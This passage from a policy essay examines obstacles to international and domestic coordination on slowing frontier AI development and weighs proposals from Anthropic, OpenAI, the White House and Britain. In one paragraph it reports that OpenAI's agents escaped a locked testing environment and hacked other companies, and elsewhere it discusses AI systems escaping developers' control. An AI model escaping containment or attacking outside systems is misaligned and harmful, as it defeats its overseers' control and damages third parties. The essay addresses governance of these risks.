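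Rendall and his co-authors suggest that states share research on AI safety to reassure one another, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions can also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Sharing safety research is a weak signal of peaceful intentions, because an aggressive government would have the same selfish reason to do it. Easing chip controls would be a stronger signal but would do more harm if China really were racing.

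### Interests, agencies and votes

If organized interests are the obstacle, a government can reduce their influence, reduce their losses or move the decision out of their reach. American courts protect much political spending as free speech, so it is easier to make companies disclose their lobbying than to limit it. The government could reduce losses by offering public contracts for safety testing or helping towns that had counted on a new data centre.

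The design of a rule also affects who loses from it. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a limit on what models can do would not. Inspectors would prefer the cap because they can count chips. A government that thinks foreign distrust is the main obstacle should therefore lean towards the cap, and one more worried about opposition from chipmakers should lean towards the limit on capability.

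An independent regulator takes decisions away from officials whom companies can reward. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that the United States should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical tests for the most advanced models. Parekh compares Amodei's later proposal for evaluators inside AI companies to the examiners who work on site at large banks. On-site examiners can see things a company would leave out of a report, but they may come to share the company's point of view, and having American examiners inside the largest banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

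If rivalry between agencies explains the failure to act, the remedy is a clear mandate. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both acted against Anthropic with powers that Congress had not designed for AI safety. A law could specify which agency tests models, which one can stop a release and what evidence it needs to do so.

OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the government's main evaluator of advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan looks like a list of obligations, but its steps must happen in order and have unstated prerequisites. One is presumably an agency with enough expert staff to run the tests. CAISI's position is also awkward because the Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports.

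If elections and ratification rules are the obstacle, governments can use side payments to win votes or make agreements that do not need a treaty vote. An ordinary law needs fewer senators than a treaty, usually 60 to end debate, but it also needs a House majority and the president's signature. Company commitments, state laws and understandings between governments need no vote in Congress, but they are easier to abandon. Side payments can undo some of the restraint they help secure, as they did with New START. For example, a president might win votes for AI limits by promising more money for military AI.

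### Agreements between opponents

Governments with incompatible political systems can still make narrow agreements. They could promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developers' control. Neither promise would require China to loosen censorship or the United States to approve of one-party rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for taking steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

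Narrow agreements work by leaving out whatever would threaten either political system, and that may include the most dangerous activity. The 1963 test ban, for example, didn't cover underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades.

If the two countries have learned to see each other as competitors in a race, officials can change how they talk about AI and give people on both sides reasons to work together. Rendall and his co-authors think bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety would be an important first step. Contact gives each side better evidence about the other, and joint projects let officials experience the other side as a partner. But Soviet specialists spent years meeting Western arms control experts before a leader wanted their ideas, so expert contact may be too slow if the danger is only a year or two away.

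### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

| Remedy | Problem it assumes | Actual problem | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | The governments distrust each other | Companies or agencies at home profit from the race | The inspections would work, but the government never agrees to them or weakens the limits later |
| Restraint by one country | Its own industry invented the race | The rival is racing to win | The rival gains a lead that may be impossible to recover |
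| One agency with a clear mandate | Agencies pull policy in different directions | The president wants to race | The government races more efficiently |
| An agreement that avoids a treaty vote | A minority of senators blocks a popular deal | Most legislators distrust the rival | The next president withdraws |
| Narrow deals only | The political systems cannot be reconciled | Ordinary distrust | The two sides miss the chance of a broader agreement |
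| Softer language and joint research | The rivalry is a habit | The rival wants to dominate | The rival gains knowledge and time |

Sometimes one remedy fails because the problem has two causes. In the payoff example, suppose American decision-makers gain a private benefit of 1.2 from racing and see an 80 percent chance that China will hold back. Inspection alone would not persuade them to hold back, because with a private benefit of 1 or more they would race even if they were certain that China would not. Compensation that cut the benefit to 0.5 would also fail alone, because they would still need to see an 83 percent chance that China will hold back. With both remedies they would need only 75 percent, so they would hold back. An official who tried each remedy separately might wrongly conclude that neither was useful.

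If a decisive lead is possible, the most dangerous mistake is probably to hold back alone while a rival races. Racing against a rival that would have held back can be just as bad if the race could end in a loss of control over AI. A government unsure which situation it faces should prefer steps it can reverse quickly.

### What current proposals would change

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed it. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort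 to develop tools to slow automated AI development. The employees said these tools did not yet exist. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking for a slowdown now.

Better tools would remove a technical obstacle to trust, and research on them threatens nobody's profits. But the tools would not make a company or a president want to use them. A government could also keep funding research instead of setting limits.

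Amodei's November outline is aimed mainly at the companies' fear of one another. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Government agencies, or testers they license, could block a release or even a training run. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure and the need to keep pace with competitors, which is a good argument for a law that binds every company.

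Suppose an AI model needs 120 days to build its successor, and each new model works twice as fast as the last. Ten generations would take about 240 days. A 14-day wait between generations would stretch this to a year, and a 90-day wait to almost three years. But if one company waits 14 days and its rival does not wait, the first will have built three generations by the time its rival has built ten. Nobody knows whether AI development will speed up like this, but if it does, even a short wait could be hard for one company to keep up alone.

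The outline leaves two large obstacles in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but as Parekh notes, a federal law would still need the president's signature. Amodei also opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep the chip controls while seeking coordination with China. Beijing's objection to his September essay therefore still applies.

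OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. For example, if a model consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10.

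A shared measure could help companies trust one another by showing each how close the others were to the limit. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Parekh points out that the proposal also has no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Still, companies that distrust each other have little reason to keep an agreement that nobody enforces, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law.

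The White House accord of 29 September has the president's support and did not need a vote in Congress. Six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

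Audits may reveal problems inside a company, but the accord does not make any company slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor chosen by the company also has a reason to keep its client happy. The accord may still lead to something stronger, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

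Britain's proposal would reach beyond American companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always control AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

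Almost any government can accept this principle, whatever its ideology, and it presents AI as a danger to everyone instead of a contest between two countries. But the G20 cannot enforce its declarations, and because it works by consensus, any member can insist on vaguer wording. The compact would also give Washington and Beijing no way to check on each other unless the independent checks allow foreign inspection.

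### The regulatory-capture objection

David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, again called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large AI companies can afford but the makers of many small, customized models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

His reasoning about costs is sound. If compliance cost $50 million for each model, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $5 billion model but 50 percent to the cost of a $100 million one. If the rules covered only models that cost more than $1 billion, no company would pay more than 5 percent extra. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which would also exempt weak models. But as AI becomes cheaper to build, small companies may make models that cross the threshold, and compliance would again add a large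 percentage to their costs.

According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates often reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a reason to regulate small models, but doing so would make Sacks's worry about costs more serious. A government could address both concerns by paying for the tests itself.

A better reply to the charge of capture is that parts of Amodei's plan would be inconvenient for Anthropic. The government could stop the company from training a model, states could pass stricter laws, and following the rules would not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulators would more likely want a weak federal law that overrides state laws. Anthropic could still gain if its competitors found the rules harder to meet.

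Other critics accept the charge of self-interest but want stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

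Legislators can accept an AI company's warning and let independent experts write the rules. This is more convincing than treating the company's self-interest as a reason to do nothing. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though it also suited American chemical companies. Writing the rules will still require some help from AI companies, because few people outside them know how the most advanced models work.

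### Measures that suit several diagnoses

Some measures would help under several of the explanations and do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, so policymakers don't have to settle the argument about causes before acting.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. A hotline can keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if the two sides distrust each other. It is narrow enough for ideological opponents to accept, gives officials practice in solving a problem together, and needs no treaty vote. Even a government determined to win the AI race has reason to want a warning when a rival's AI escapes. Governments may hide embarrassing incidents, but they can already do that without a hotline.

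Outside evaluation makes sense whether companies distrust one another or are hiding risks to protect their profits. It would also give legislators and voters evidence from outside the companies and the White House, making both exaggeration and false reassurance harder. A country that already tests its own companies could show the results to a foreign government if the two negotiated limits. But the evaluators would need independent funding, and foreign governments would have little reason to trust the results unless they could check some of them.

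Better security at AI companies is useful whether or not China is racing. A thief who copies a model can quickly erase a company's lead, so a company that protects its models can move more slowly. Some of the same controls make it harder for an AI system to escape. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues after it delayed training its next model, according to The Straits Times. But tighter secrecy can make a laboratory look more threatening to other countries.

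Governments could also adopt limits that tighten only when others adopt them. An American law might begin with a 14-day wait and extend it to 60 days once China had a similar rule. If China refused, American developers would be delayed by only 14 days, and an agreement would require little trust between the two countries. But the longer wait would require a way to confirm that Chinese developers were waiting too, the kind of tool requested in the July statement.
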